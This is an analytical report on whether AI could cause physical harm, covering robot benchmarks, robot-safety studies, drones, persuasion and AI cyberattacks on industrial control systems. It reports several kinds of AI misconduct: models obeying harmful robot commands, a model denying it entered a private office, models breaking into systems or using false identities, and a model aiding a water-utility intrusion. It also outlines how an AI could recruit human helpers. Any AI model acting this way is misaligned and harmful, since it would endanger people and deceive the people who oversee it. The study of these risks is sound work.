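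The evidence for navigation is less direct. The makers of the underwater robots publish no reliability figures, so Rivière and Denain inferred from several years of paid use that the robots must be well over 99 per cent reliable. Their inference is reasonable, because customers would stop paying for robots that kept getting lost, but how often people step in is unknown. Wheeled delivery robots still occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road.

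Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle to wider use is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task it has practised, with the same objects. One example is the Robot Olympics, a set of hard household challenges. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, its designer says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned both from demonstrations, using only cameras. Yet Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time overall. The robot was about five times slower than a person at turning the key, and the company did not show it opening a lock it hadn't practised on.

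With more practice, robots can become reliable at a narrow task such as folding laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help and got 99.4 per cent right. Clothes are more varied, and Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95 per cent on T-shirts and shorts but 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. Laundry and tidying were also the two household tasks with real evidence that robots could use their skills in new places, since Physical Intelligence's robots had done both in homes that were not in their training data.

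Rivière and Denain think speed matters less because robots can work 20 hours a day. But robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, and 20 hours is only 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so even a robot working at a third of human speed does less in a day than one worker. Their argument is stronger for homes, where the owner can go out and leave the robot folding laundry.

Some of these grades are already out of date. In August 2026 the Chinese company X Square Robot livestreamed an arm picking parcels from a messy pile and feeding them onto a sorting line. The company reports that the arm handled 1,816 parcels an hour, or about one every two seconds, with over 98 per cent accuracy (X Square Robot, 2026). That accuracy still allows up to about 36 mistakes an hour.

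In a newer test of transfer, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an industrial two-armed robot 80 per cent of the time, although nobody had collected folding data on that robot, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company says this matches experienced human operators on their first try with the robot. The model's other main demonstration, putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, is less convincing because the model failed without step-by-step guidance and its training data included a robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence concedes that with so much training data it can hardly be certain which tasks are new.

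All these grades measure usefulness rather than danger. A warehouse can't use a robot that fails at a third of its picks, but someone who wants to cause damage may be able to accept many failures, as long as the failures don't reveal the plan.

### PhAIL's measurements

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, tests robot models on one task that many warehouses need. A person puts several items in a box, and a robot arm has to move them one by one into another box, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. The software picks at random which model runs next, and the operator doesn't know which it is, so expectations can't affect how the operator sets up or scores a run. All the models trained on the same recorded demonstrations of the task. People also did the job, both with their bare hands and by teleoperation, which means controlling the same robot from a distance. *Introducing PhAIL* gives the results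 from March 2026:

| What moved the items | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Minutes between failures or human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's hands | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| A person teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

PhAIL reported that the best model worked at 5 per cent of the speed of a person using their bare hands. Much of that gap was not due to the model. A person controlling the robot remotely worked at only a quarter of bare-hand speed, because of the gripper, the arm and the awkwardness of remote control. The model worked at about a fifth of that person's speed. Comparing the model with a remote operator is therefore a fairer test of the software, though the comparison with bare hands is more useful for deciding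 whether to buy the robot.

In the launch figures, models also did best on the objects with the most training data. They moved about 50 per cent of the wooden spoons, which had 340 minutes of demonstrations, and 27 per cent of the batteries, which had 134. This is weak evidence that more data would help, because there were only four kinds of object and a small battery may be harder to pick up than a spoon.

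Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, improved on these measures by separating delays from errors that the robot can't undo. A robot that runs out of time might have finished with a few more seconds, but extra time won't help one that has dropped an item outside both boxes. Arkhangelskiy treats a lost item as taking infinitely long, but counts it as 240 seconds when averaging. A robot that placed 95 items in 60 seconds each and lost five would average 69 seconds per item. By this measure, the best model was about seven times slower than a person controlling the robot remotely.

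Most runs that fell short did so because they ran out of time, which happened in 64 to 89 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Robots lost items less often, but losses would matter more in a long job. π0.5 dropped items outside the workspace on 4.2 per cent of its operations. If those losses were independent, then even with unlimited time it would have about a 71 per cent chance of moving eight items without losing any, and about a 12 per cent chance with 50.

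By November, PhAIL's fastest model reportedly made 3.08 successful picks a minute, against 1.83 for a person teleoperating the robot, although the model was less reliable (71.2 per cent against 94.7). Both were slower than the teleoperated robot in March, which moved 330 items an hour, or 5.5 a minute, and completed every run. People are unlikely to have become three times slower in eight months, so the two teleoperation baselines probably come from different set-ups. Arkhangelskiy's slides for an April talk, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), list a two-armed robot and more tasks among PhAIL's plans, which could account for the change.

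The model is nearly three times as fast as March's best, which handled 1.07 items a minute. Some of that gain may be real progress, but if the task or the robot changed, it is unclear how much. If the reliability percentages are shares of attempted picks, the model failed about 1.2 times a minute and the teleoperator about once every ten minutes. A warehouse would have to weigh the extra picks against the cost of clearing up after failures.

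### General-purpose models with robot bodies

General-purpose models have improved faster on some simple tasks. In Robocurve's test of putting a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded about 5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 95%. Luck is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, even if each model had only 20 attempts. But this was a single task, and it allowed the model to stop and think between movements.

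Part of the improvement on such tests comes from the harness, the software around the model. With a better harness, Robocurve reportedly raised the success rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, from 66 to 97 per cent on six tasks. If a job took ten such steps and the robot couldn't recover from a failed one, its chance of finishing would rise from 1.6 to 74 per cent. However, Robocurve chose those six tasks because they were the easiest, so the result is weak evidence of how well Astra would do ordinary chores.

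Time and cost still rule out most uses. Even with the improved software, an hour of Astra's work standing bottles upright would cost about $190, far more than a person's wage. But the cost is falling steeply. With the original software, each success cost about $329, including the cost of failed attempts.

In November, Artificial Analysis tested a wider range of skills with the simulated Unitree G1 humanoid mentioned earlier. Nine general-purpose models controlled it by writing code. They had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for themselves. The scored attempts then took place in scenes with different room layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1.

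The scores include partial credit for unfinished work, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also did very well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it completed all 40 attempts at those four tasks, it completed 21 of the 60 at the other six. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes.

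Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. This fits the difference Rivière and Denain found between moving around and handling things, although a simulator may also get the contact between fingers and cloth wrong. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. Such unreliability would be a serious fault in a robot that helped a frail person out of bed.

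### Why robot scores are hard to compare

GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top model on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialized robot models. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks that test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, open-ended instructions, and coping with unfamiliar scenes, which may contain up to 25 distracting objects. In one memory task, the robot watches an object disappear along a conveyor and later has to pick out another of the same kind. The benchmark also includes 18 tasks for real robots.

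Understanding Robots broke down Astra's average score and found that the model struggled with precise work, such as putting tubes in a rack, but excelled at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. A few more precision tasks might have put another model first. Suppose model A scores 80 on knowledge and 20 on precision, while model B scores 40 and 50. A wins by 50 to 45 if half the tasks test each skill, but B wins by about 47 to 40 if two-thirds test precision. RoboDojo has since given systems like Astra a separate ranking.

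The choice of measure can change which model ranks first, even on a single task. In Arkhangelskiy's data, GR00T had the most successes within 30 seconds, while π0.5 had the highest average speed relative to a person. ACT was the most likely to beat a person on any one pick because some of its successes were very quick, but more of its picks were slow or failed. Camera position mattered more than the choice between the top two models. GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8 to 35.6 per cent when the camera stood on the side where one box partly hid the other.

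Most tests also have too few trials to rank models with similar success rates. Arkhangelskiy found that published studies typically run each model 10 to 20 times per task, but reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points using success rates alone takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials. He reduces this to a few dozen for some pairs of models by comparing the full spread of completion times. Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of 70 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. Astra's ten successes out of ten with the bottles are encouraging, but a robot that succeeds three-quarters of the time would also get a perfect score in about one in 18 such tests.

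High reliability takes even longer to establish. To be fairly sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Somebody usually has to put everything back after each attempt, and the robots overheat or break. Understanding Robots reports that the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 attempts on six robots. At that pace, 3,000 attempts at a single task would take four weeks.

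Testing in simulation is far cheaper than testing on real robots, but the simulator has to model friction, mass and contact accurately. Robocurve, a company that tests models on real robots, warns in its profile published by the start-up investor Y Combinator that models which look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, although few roboticists would disagree. Nvidia reports that its RoboLab simulator ranks robot models in much the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. A good simulator may therefore show which of two models is better, but not how often either would succeed in a real kitchen.

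RoboArena, which relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models, has also had problems. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up as judges but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which it treats as a form of benchmark hacking. Developers can also raise a score without cheating. Nvidia points out that a model tested in the same simulated rooms it trained in may score well only because it has memorized them. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a robot beat the human record for 100 metres, but the robot runners could not stop as a person would. They ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

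A model's score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. MolmoAct, for example, succeeded 86 per cent of the time on LIBERO's simulated kitchen tasks. On RoboChallenge, which uses 30 tasks with real robots, the best model in January 2026 had a success rate of 50.33 per cent and was the only one above 50. The RoboChallenge results come from Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026), which relied partly on a statement from the model's developer, Spirit AI.

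Some of the strongest systems may not appear on any public ranking. Understanding Robots notes that almost no one has independently tested the leading American robot models. Those on the leaderboards come mostly from organisations that release their models openly, such as Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. Generalist, Skild and Dyna have instead published impressive videos. Their models may be much better than the ranked ones, or the videos may show only their robots' best attempts.

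## Harm by machines that AI controls directly

Robots still mostly fail at tasks that need fine hand control, such as gripping crockery, but many ways of hurting people don't require that skill. The harm a machine can do depends more on how much energy it releases, who or what is within its reach, and how accurate it must be to do damage.

### Energy, access and room for error

A moving object carries an energy of

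E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) carries about 170,000 joules, and a 1 kg drone at 20 m/s carries 200. The drone could injure someone it hit, but the car has more than 800 times as much energy and could easily kill them.

A drone that carries a weapon, however, only has to deliver the energy stored in its load. Half a kilogram of explosive releases about 2 million joules, roughly 12 times the energy of the moving car. The explosion also harms people the drone never touches, so the drone can miss its target by more than a robot hand can when reaching for a cup.

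A weak machine can also release energy already stored near it. A common 10,000 mAh power bank holds about 130,000 joules, not much less than the car, though a burning battery releases it over seconds or minutes instead of all at once. A robot arm that can barely lift the battery could start a fire by putting it in the wrong place. A knife needs very little energy to injure someone because its edge concentrates a small force on a tiny area.

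How much harm a robot can do depends as much on its access to people as on its energy. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that industrial safety standards assumed engineers could map the path of a robot arm and then put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. Robots in homes and hospitals work out their movements as they go, so there is no fixed path to fence off, and frail people may be within reach. A robot can harm some of them with almost no force, for example by taking away a wheelchair, crutch or cane. In tests that Lindahl (2025) describes, AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to do this.

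Driving leaves much more room for error than handling objects. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has about 85 cm to spare on each side, whereas the gripper in the earlier example had 1 cm on each side of the cup. This is partly why companies could automate driving before they could automate loading a dishwasher, even though mistakes in driving are far more dangerous.

These examples weaken the sceptic's premise that physical harm requires skilled action, at least if "skilled" means dexterous, but they don't show that an AI could cause a catastrophe with such machines. One car or drone seldom kills more than a few people, so large-scale harm would require many of them, plus fuel, maintenance and, for armed drones, a supply of weapons.

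### Driverless cars

A self-driving car needs little dexterity, but it has to react quickly every time. On a dry road, a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 16 metres. If its software starts braking half a second late, the car is still moving at about 10 m/s when it reaches the point where it should have stopped, with nearly half its kinetic energy left.

The published record suggests that software can drive a car reliably. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its cars with human drivers over tens of millions of miles and found that its cars had far fewer crashes that caused injuries. There are good reasons for caution, because the company did the analysis itself and chose where its cars would drive. However, American regulators require Waymo to report crashes, so outsiders can at least check the figures for its cars. The crash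 rate for human drivers is harder to estimate, because people don't report many of their minor collisions.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. Just as it takes 3,000 attempts without a failure to establish a failure rate below one in 1,000, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. It would need more miles if it had one or two deaths. The results would also apply only to the system that produced them. Another company's cars, with different sensors or on icy roads, could do much worse.

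Driverless taxis show that a heavy, fast machine can operate among people without often injuring them. But the taxis in a fleet run nearly the same software, so their mistakes aren't independent. A bad update could give the whole fleet the same fault at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

### Military drones

A drone described as "autonomous" may carry out only some steps of an attack by itself. The steps are flying to the area, searching for targets, deciding which to attack, steering towards it and setting off the weapon. Software has long been able to fly a set route. In the war in Ukraine, some attack drones also steer themselves over the last stretch. A pilot still picks the target on a video screen, and the software then keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

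It is well established that drones finish attacks that people have started. Some makers say their drones can also search for targets and choose among them, but the public evidence for this is much weaker. Companies have a reason to exaggerate what their drones can do, and armies have reasons to hide how they use them. A video of a strike seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target, and the wreckage may look the same either way. It is therefore unclear how often drones chose their victims without anyone's approval in 2025 and 2026.

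A simple weapon can choose its own targets and be deadly if those targets are easy to recognise. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radars it detects. A person decides where and when to launch it, but no one selects the radar it hits. The Harpy only has to recognise a radio signal, which is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

### Clumsiness, obedience and a machine's own aims

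A robot can hurt someone by accident, for instance if it misjudges a distance and drops a hot pan. It can also hurt someone by obeying a user who wants to do harm. Or it could cause harm while pursuing an aim that its users didn't give it. Better sensors help prevent accidents, but they also make the robot more useful to a malicious user.

In September 2026, Robocurve, the company that tested Astra on bottles and bowls, tested whether AI models would obey requests that a safe robot should refuse. The study, called RoboHarm, gave three models control of a pair of robot arms and used five requests. One was to stab a doll, and the other four could cause household accidents involving heat, electricity, a battery and incompatible chemicals. Each model received each request 20 times in the same words, and human reviewers assessed every trial, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI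 robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*.

Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives these results from Robocurve's report:

| Model | Trials | Refusals on safety grounds | Attempts | Completed | Share of attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
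| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |

Fable refused the doll task every time, usually within about 23 seconds, and attempted the other four tasks in all 80 trials. Astra stabbed the doll in 17 of 20 trials and never refused that task on safety grounds. Tom's Hardware points out that the doll request was the only one to name a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which of the two made Fable refuse.

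MolmoAct2, a robot model from the Allen Institute for AI, cannot refuse in words, so its low completion rate reflects a lack of skill rather than caution. The arms overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, but excluding those trials changes each model's completion rate by less than three percentage points.

The study mainly tested what the models would try to do, rather than how much damage would have followed. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the surviving records don't fully establish whether every appliance was on or what every container held. The results also don't show how often robots have accidents, or whether a model would harm anyone without being told to.

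### Refusing in words and obeying in action

Robocurve and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a larger version in October, reported in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026). They gave general-purpose models the same five requests through different interfaces. Six models refused 72 per cent of the requests sent as text, but refused in only 18 per cent of the 612 trials in which they steered a real robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse in any of its robot trials.

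Part of the explanation is that the models didn't recognise what was in front of them. GPT-6 Sol never identified the doll, describing it as a bag. But the refusal rate hardly changed when Sun and colleagues told the models in simulation what the objects were. The models refused the battery request in 68 of 70 samples when asked for a plan in text, with the same list of objects, but never when they had to carry it out.

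Models often identified an object correctly but didn't account for what would happen to it. Fable read the warning labels in 21 of 22 chemical trials and went ahead in 18 of those 21. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll and stabbed it in three attempts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stabbing a doll isn't itself violence. However, the same model had refused the request every time in text.

Refusal rates depend a good deal on the set-up. In the October study, two of the six models refused none of their 40 doll trials, so the other four must have refused 70 of the remaining 78. Astra, one of those four, must have refused at least about half of its trials, although it had refused none on safety grounds in September. Both Claude models gave instructions for the doll task whenever a user asked for them in text, so even on this task a model can be less careful when writing instructions than when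 controlling a robot.

Robocurve's scenes test whether a model recognises a bad request. A request that is usually harmless can also be dangerous in some situations. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

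*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is a benchmark of eleven tasks in which following a user's request can cause harm. In one, a user who needs a chopping board asks the robot to move the knife off it, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The benchmark tested six general-purpose models on each task in several forms, from a question in a chat to control of a simulated arm, and always included the clue to the danger. The models chose the harmful action in 14 per cent of cases when they only answered questions, but carried it out in 47 per cent when they controlled the arm. Failure to notice the danger does not fully explain these results, because the models had pointed it out beforehand in 73 per cent of all unsafe cases. When a user pushed back against a refusal, models controlling a robot gave way about twice as often as models in a chat.

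The whole increase came from the three models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent without a clear trend, and the two GPT models, including Astra, never exceeded 10 per cent. Astra's low rate is hard to reconcile with its 97 attempts in September. In Alt's simulator the models had ready-made actions such as "pick" and "pour", whereas Robocurve's had to position the grippers themselves, which might have left them less attention for the purpose of the task. The requests and scoring also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it does suggest that a model has no single refusal rate.

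*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also became less safe when they controlled a robot. The five Claude models tested nearly always behaved well in text versions of six everyday situations, but in a simulated home, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute much of the drop in safety to the models misunderstanding their surroundings. They designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30 per cent isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a real home.

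In such mistakes, the user means no harm and the robot may move accurately. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, though *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes similar behaviour on a real arm. The researchers asked Astra, which controlled the arm, to do tasks that put water on or above an exposed computer memory module. They ran each task only once, so the results can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

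A malicious user may not need the model to miss anything, because researchers have also circumvented the safeguards of robots controlled by language models.

### Limits on movement and checks on purpose

Robots usually have some protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The harness that Robocurve used slows movements that are too fast and blocks those that go out of bounds. Slowing down makes collisions much less dangerous. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, but only about 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s. Slowing down doesn't prevent harm from stored energy, such as when an arm puts a battery in water.

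*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) found that this harness never prompted the model to consider whether it should carry out an instruction. The model could give up only if a goal was impossible. The researchers added a step that checked the instruction for harm while the robot was running. This check would have stopped all 15 of their hazardous instructions and none of the harmless ones.

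This remedy is easy to add, and it makes sense if models judge actions better when asked about them directly. But a check that caught all 15 out of 15 in testing could still miss nearly one in five. The tests covered only three household tasks, each with a hazard the researchers had named. A check can't stop a danger it fails to recognise, such as a doll it mistakes for a bag, or a real child in poor light. The robot's owner could also remove the check.

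Model developers have mostly worked on judgement. OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent, but the tests OpenAI describes took place in web browsers and office software. In 2025, Google DeepMind released a benchmark called ASIMOV with its Gemini Robotics models. It tests whether a model can recognise unsafe situations, some based on hospital injury records. Models need this ability, but Alt's results show that a model can recognise a danger and still go ahead.

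Models can also refuse too often. In Alt's tests, the safest models tended to be too cautious when there was no danger. A robot that won't hand a cook a knife isn't much use in a kitchen, and its owner may look for a less careful model. Popular AI therefore recommends limits that still hold when the model is wrong, such as emergency stops and switches that cut the power when someone opens a gate. These are harder to apply in a home, where the robot has to work next to people and ordinary objects such as saucepans can be dangerous.

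### What greater skill would change

Better perception and control should reduce accidents per hour of work. They may not reduce the total number of accidents, because people will give more capable robots more to do and let them work closer to people. If the accident rate fell by 90% but robots worked twenty times as many hours, accidents would double. Driverless cars that replace human drivers are different because much of that driving would have happened anyway, so each improvement saves lives.

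Skill makes an obedient robot more dangerous unless its judgement also improves. In the September trials, MolmoAct2 refused nothing and completed six harmful tasks, while Fable refused 20 and completed 34, so clumsiness prevented more harm than Fable's refusals did. Astra, the most skilled of the three, completed the most. The models still moved slowly and imprecisely, as *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* also found, so a more skilled robot that was just as willing to obey would probably complete more harmful tasks. Better perception could help a model see that a "bag" is a doll, but it wouldn't have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in the cases where the model had already identified the doll.

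There is very little evidence about robots that pursue aims of their own. The closest evidence comes from security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The models had been given that task and did not invent a goal, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off some of their safeguards for the tests. Even so, the break-ins are a reason not to assume that a robot will keep to what its user intended.

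People might also be slow to find out what a robot has done. In simulated robot tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. An owner who relied on the robot's account would have no reason to check. For now, the weak grip and slow reactions that keep robots from doing laundry would also limit a robot with a harmful aim, but they would not limit a car or an armed drone, which needs no hands.

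## Acting through people and computer-controlled equipment

Somebody still has to put a car or an armed drone under an AI's command. Many people who worry about AI think it could act in the physical world without a machine of its own, because so many people and so much equipment respond to messages.

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with internet access can do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for help. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, for example, users protested in large numbers, although the model had only been flattering them by habit. Hundreds of people also turned up for a Halloween parade that a language model had invented. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

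These examples show that many people will act on a model's output. But the people involved already wanted to do what they did, whether that was keeping a product they liked or watching a parade.

Lee questions how much an AI can achieve by thinking. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarizes a 2014 article in which he argued that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power. A later comment at Understanding AI, apparently his, calls experiments and other interactions with the physical world "perspiration". It gives the example of a million AI systems designing a rocket while thinking 100 times as fast as people. They might finish the drawings within days, but someone would still have to build the engines, test them and find out why they blew up.

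Constantin takes a similar view in *Rethinking AI*. She has dropped other doubts about AI and now expects the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later, but she still thinks that "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction with the physical world".

One of Lee's readers argues that an AI could get money and then pay or persuade people "to be its hands as needed". That would give it access to the physical world, but the engineers it hired couldn't test an engine any faster than other engineers. So Lee's objection is strong against plans that need new technology, but much weaker against plans that use existing vehicles, chemicals or factories.

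### Persuading, paying and deceiving people

An AI that works through people leaves nearly all the perception and movement to them. Someone delivering a parcel, for example, finds the right door, copes with a broken lift and notices if the parcel is leaking. The AI still has to judge whom to ask, what to offer and whether the person has done the job. It may have only the person's messages and photographs as evidence, and the person could be lying.

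The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), first published in June, describes four experiments in which AI models and people held text conversations with paid online participants.

On British policy questions, the models shifted participants' opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the questions and prepared for about eight hours. Models limited to human writing speed and message length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so the models' advantage seems to come from writing more. At full speed they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and participants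 could barely tell the false claims from the true ones.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Each first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, or with a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chats, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

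The donors gave away a few pence of an unexpected pound, at no risk to themselves, for a cause that almost everyone approves of. Someone who helps with an attack, by contrast, may have to work at it for weeks, keep it secret, break the law and overcome their own conscience. The experiment didn't measure whether AI can get people to do that, and no ethics committee would allow an experiment that did.

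Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI whose plan took months would therefore have to keep talking to its helpers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get so much of someone's attention outside a paid survey, and that an AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to persuade.

An AI wouldn't have to sway the average person, though. It could approach a great many people and rely on the few who agree. If each person helps with probability p and reports the approach with probability q, the chance that a helper comes forward before anyone makes a report is

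p/(p + q)

If one person in 10,000 would help an AI system and one in 1,000 would report it, a system that approached people at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding a helper before being reported. These numbers are illustrative, and the police might ignore the first report. Paying people for work that looks ordinary would improve the odds, since most couriers would accept such a job and see nothing to report. However, someone would eventually have to do the part that doesn't look ordinary.

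In AISI tests with the usual safeguards removed, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to try to deceive a real software developer, but failed, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*.

### Operating industrial equipment

Modern factories and waterworks already have sensors and motors connected to computers. The sensors provide labelled numbers, such as the pressure in a tank, so an AI wouldn't have to judge distances from a picture. Electronic controllers make the fast corrections, so the AI would only have to choose settings, much as a slow model can steer a four-legged robot by sending a speed and direction to its walking policy.

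Slow reactions matter less here too. If water flows into a 1,000-cubic-metre tank at 100 cubic metres an hour, the level takes an hour to rise by a tenth of the tank's height. A model that needs 18.6 seconds per decision, as GPT-6 Astra did in Nvidia's simulated robot tests, could make more than 190 decisions in that time. Control room staff also have that hour to notice the problem and respond.

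The AI could still fail, because it has to get into the network, find out what each setting does and avoid alerting the operators. Some protection also doesn't depend on software. A spring-loaded relief valve, for instance, opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, whatever command the control computer sends.

AISI uses simulated networks called "cyber ranges" to test how well models attack networks. One of them, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

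By May, a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No model had completed it before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The test was also easier than a real attack because the network was small, the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

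Newer models are much better at the part where Mythos Preview got stuck in April. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats: the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, a set-up error gave the models more access than intended, and no security team was there to respond. The network also had no industrial plant attached.

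Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells security services, connected real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm in an isolated laboratory and gave AI models eight attack goals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight, and in the last test took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the outer defences to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

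Munkittrick had conceded in Discover Magazine that a rogue AI might disrupt communications networks, but thought it couldn't do much outside a computer. The moving arm contradicts that, though only in a laboratory. The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test doesn't show how they would fare against operators who were trying to stop them. One controller also rejected a command to stop at first, and in one run a local setting blocked the remote start of a motor.

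Planning looks easier for the models than execution. Frenos, another security company, tested ten models on supplied descriptions of water and power systems. The top three produced attack plans that Frenos considered workable about nine times in ten. But according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. In a real plant, such mistakes could stop the attack or reveal it.

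### What it takes to damage a plant

An intruder who reaches a plant's controls still has to know how to do serious damage with them. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Few reached the machinery, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that those few differed mainly in how well the attackers understood the machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. But a program written to sabotage Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a coding error.

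A general-purpose model could supply some of this knowledge. When a human attacker used Claude in an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Claude pointed out a gateway to the industrial equipment and explained why it mattered. The attacker had not known the gateway was there. On the attacker's instructions, Claude then tried to get through it and failed. Help Net Security concludes that such a model provides the knowledge whose scarcity has kept these attacks rare.

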